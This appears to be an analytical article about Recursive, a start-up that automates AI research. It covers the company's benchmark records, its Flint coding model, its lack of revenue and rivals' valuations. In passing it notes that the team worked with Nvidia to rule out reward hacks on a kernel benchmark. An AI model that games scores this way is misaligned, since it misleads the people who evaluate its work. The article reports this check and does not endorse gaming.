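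Recursive also tried the system on a much cruder starting program, and it cut the error from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, slightly better than the community's best. The company concedes that the system may not have discovered these improvements independently, because its AI models may already have learned the techniques the community used.

The speedrun is the most useful of the three for comparing AI with people. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, said in April that such contests resemble real AI research and let researchers compare agents' contributions with human progress over time. By that standard 2.2 seconds is a modest gain, although each second gets harder to save once people have found the easy improvements. In July METR (2026) added that results like these are difficult to compare with human effort, and that successes are more likely to be reported than failures.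 An outsider can't tell from three wins how often Recursive's system fails.

SOL-ExecBench measures kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics chip. A score of 1 is the estimated limit of the hardware, so Recursive narrowed the average gap from 0.301 to 0.246. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a conference talk with the same title as the company's post, Socher (2026) said that the team had no specialist in writing kernels and had worked with Nvidia to rule out reward hacks. Nvidia owns shares in Recursive, so it has a financial interest in the results. But its chips also depend on this kind of software, so fake improvements would be no use to it.

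People still made several important decisions. They chose the tests, and therefore which scores to improve, started the NanoChat run from existing code, and moved the solution to a newer Nvidia chip for a fair comparison. Within those limits, the system ran the research loop itself. Socher said it beat the NanoChat record in a little more than a day or two and the kernel record in a couple of days. He didn't mention how many chips it used or what they cost.

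These results contradict Huxiu's claim on 14 October that even Recursive had not produced any verifiable results, since the company had released material from the June runs four months earlier. Huxiu's other claim, that no company has yet completed the loop of AI improving AI, is better supported. In June, Recursive's system had improved small models and kernels, not itself. Socher called this kind of work an important milestone but "not actual RSI" (recursive self-improvement). By his definition, an AI has to recognise its own shortcomings, have access to everything from its training to the tools around it, and then update all of that in its next version.

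### What automatic scoring leaves out

Recursive chose tests with clear scores, fast experiments and little random variation, and wrote that these features make the tests well suited to automated research. On such tests, a system can make progress even if most of its ideas are bad, because it can try many and keep the few that work.

GV, however, was backing the promise of "50,000 PhDs" that would go on to work in other sciences. Scientists often have to choose a question before anyone can score the answer. They may also have to decide whether a method that works on a small model is worth testing on one a thousand times larger, when a single experiment could take weeks.

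Other researchers have tested AI on work closer to this, with poor results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which summarizes work at the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

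R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a similar test by researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. They gave AI agents six days to investigate the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then graded the result. The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they struggled to recognise when an approach had failed.

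Neither test used Recursive's system, and the second used models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones. The tests are therefore evidence that the June benchmarks leave out something important, but weaker evidence that Recursive's system would fail at it.

Recursive also has to offer something that customers can't get by renting a general-purpose model. Prime Intellect, an AI start-up, had several such models compete without internet access in another version of the NanoGPT contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, did much better than the rest. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, but a company that only wants faster training may not need one.

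The most important thing missing is evidence of continued gains, which a single record can't provide. Recursive could test for such gains by giving successive versions of its system the same problem and amount of compute. If each version found an equally large gain faster than the last one did, the case for a high valuation would be much stronger.

### Flint, a free coding model

Recursive released its first model, Flint, on 21 October, five months after the company launched. Flint writes code and is small enough to run on a laptop, according to Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*. It has 40 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each token, or chunk of text.

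Recursive's *Introducing Flint* reports that Flint runs at more than 125 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro and is up to twice as fast as comparable models. It also claims the best results on coding tests within a narrow category, models of the same design with fewer than 50 billion parameters. The company warns users that Flint may need more guidance than the larger commercial models they are used to.

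Flint is more interesting as a test of Recursive's research system, which the company calls the Eureka Machine. Recursive describes three of its contributions:

- **Size and shape.** The machine started from a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, and tried different configurations. It settled on a model that is larger overall but does less work for each token.
- **Compression.** It stored the model's output layer at much lower precision than is usual, then trained the compressed model to imitate the full version. The result scored within 0.7 points of the original across the company's tests.
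- **Speed.** It wrote kernels for Apple and Nvidia chips. Nvidia says this code made Flint 55% faster on its RTX Spark machines, according to Constantin.

Recursive writes that a "small team of people and agents" built Flint in under four months, and that the machine helped develop nearly every part. Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido* (2026) reports that Socher made a stronger claim in an interview with Wired, saying that AI had made and improved almost every aspect of the process. "Helped develop" could mean anything from a few useful suggestions to most of the work, so it's hard to tell how much the people did.

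Even so, Flint is better evidence for the investors' case than the June records, because building a complete model involves many decisions that affect one another, and anyone can download the result and try it. But Flint doesn't complete the loop, which would require Flint or a successor to make the Eureka Machine better at research. Recursive says it is still building a process that improves with each new model.

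The company soon released an update, Flint 1.1, which makes fewer mistakes when operating other software. By Recursive's own measurements, the share of tasks it completed inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from 67% to 93.5%, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud*. The company attributes the improvement to new training, not to a system that detected its own weakness.

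### A product without a price

There is no sign that Recursive launched the "Level 1" training system it had planned for mid-2026. The June results came out around then, but they were the system's output. The Eureka Machine also helped make Flint, but Recursive has not announced a way for customers to use the machine itself.

Recursive has not reported any revenue either. Flint's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change the model for free, including commercially, and users don't need a Recursive account or credits. AI companies usually charge for each use of a model on their own servers. Recursive promotes Flint partly as a way to avoid those fees, but this leaves Recursive with less usage to charge for as more people run Flint on their own laptops.

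A free model may still help a start-up recruit researchers and attract developers who might later pay for a larger model. It also helps Nvidia, one of Recursive's strategic investors, because a fast, free coding model gives people a reason to buy an RTX Spark. But none of this is income for Recursive, which has promised Amazon up to $410 million and expects to sign larger compute contracts.

### No new price since May

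By early December 2026, no second round, extension or sale of existing shares had become public. Recursive could be holding private talks, but a completed round at a much higher price would be hard to keep secret, and the company would have little reason to hide it.

Amazon cited the May valuation of $4.65 billion in July when it announced the cloud contract, and Infobae repeated it in October. Neither was offering a new estimate. The company's shares have not changed hands at a known price since May, so it may be worth more or less by December.

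The $4.65 billion valuation included $650 million of new cash, so spending alone makes it unlikely that the figure is still exactly right. If Recursive had spent $100 million of that cash by December, its people, software and prospects would have to be worth $4.1 billion instead of $4 billion for the total to stay the same. Investors in a new round would have to judge whether the research had added that much.

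Flint and the June records probably made Recursive more valuable, since it had nothing to show in May. Better general-purpose models from its rivals probably made it less valuable, and without a buyer, nobody can say which effect is larger.

### What investors offered for rivals

Prices for similar companies are the nearest substitute for a new price for Recursive. The table separates money that companies have raised from valuations they were only discussing:

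| Company | Date | Status | New money | Valuation | Pre- or post-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Raised | $2 billion | $12 billion | Unclear |
| Recursive | May 2026 | Raised | $650 million | $4.65 billion | Almost certainly post-money |
| Ineffable Intelligence | By October 2026 | Raised | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion, if February's terms held | Post-money |
| Mirendil | Mid-2026 | Raised | $200 million | $1 billion | Unclear |
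| Mirendil | Three months later | Talks | Up to $1 billion | $5 billion | Post-money |
| Discovery Loop | Around August 2026 | Sought | $1 billion | About $10 billion | Unclear |
| Discovery Loop | September 2026 | Sought | – | $50 billion | Unclear |
| Discovery Loop | Early December 2026 | Reported as raised | $1.2 billion | – | – |
| Thinking Machines | 2026 | Talks | – | $40 billion or more | Unclear |

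The figure for Ineffable is inferred by adding the $1.1 billion it raised to the $4 billion pre-money valuation it was seeking in February. If Ineffable and its investors changed the price before signing, the true figure is different.

Mirendil is the closest match to Recursive. Former Anthropic researchers founded it in early 2026, it has just over 20 staff, and it also wants to build models that improve themselves, according to Инк. The venture firm Kleiner Perkins was discussing an investment of up to $1 billion. Инк reports that Mirendil's valuation rose fivefold in three months, from $1 billion to $5 billion, but the $5 billion includes the new money. If Kleiner Perkins invested the full $1 billion, the pre-money valuation would be $4 billion. The price per share would then have risen fourfold, assuming the earlier $1 billion valuation was post-money and the number of shares stayed the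 same.

Recursive's investors also agreed to a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, so Mirendil would only be catching up from a much lower valuation. Its jump therefore doesn't suggest that Recursive would be worth four or five times as much in a new round. Recursive may have become somewhat more valuable, though, because it has already released a model, while Mirendil hoped to release its flagship by the beginning of 2027. An investor willing to value Mirendil at $4 billion might value Recursive more highly, unless Mirendil has impressive unpublished results.

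Thinking Machines is a poorer comparison because investors may be paying for its model and developer platform as much as for its founders. At $40 billion, its valuation would be more than three times what it was in 2025, but by July 2026 it had released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that handles text, images and audio, according to The Code. Inkling is about 24 times the size of Flint. The company also runs Tinker, a service it can sell to developers who want to adapt models to their own needs.

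Discovery Loop shows how much founders can matter. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, started it in August with three other prominent Google researchers to automate scientific discovery. Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* cites a Business Insider report that it was seeking funding at a $50 billion valuation, weeks after seeking $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion. The company can't have achieved five times as much in a few weeks, so either investors had underestimated how many others wanted to invest, or the founders were testing how high a price they could ask.

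There is no evidence that anyone invested in Discovery Loop at a $50 billion valuation, which would be nearly 11 times Recursive's in May. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a page of news headlines, cited a Financial Times report that Discovery Loop had raised a $1.2 billion seed round led by Radical Ventures and had 43 staff. The headlines give no valuation. Radical Ventures had also co-led the company's first round, according to Mint, so the $1.2 billion may be the final total for that round rather than a new investment at $50 billion.

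Alphabet was a founding investor in Discovery Loop and supplies its cloud computing. Alphabet therefore backs at least two start-ups that are trying to automate research, so GV may have invested in Recursive without expecting it to beat the others.

None of these reports gives any company's revenue, so the valuations can't be compared in the usual way, as multiples of sales. The sample also leans towards success, because a founder who can't find investors is unlikely to announce it. A laboratory that quietly failed to raise money at $4 billion that autumn would be as relevant to Recursive's value as Discovery Loop, but it wouldn't appear in the table.
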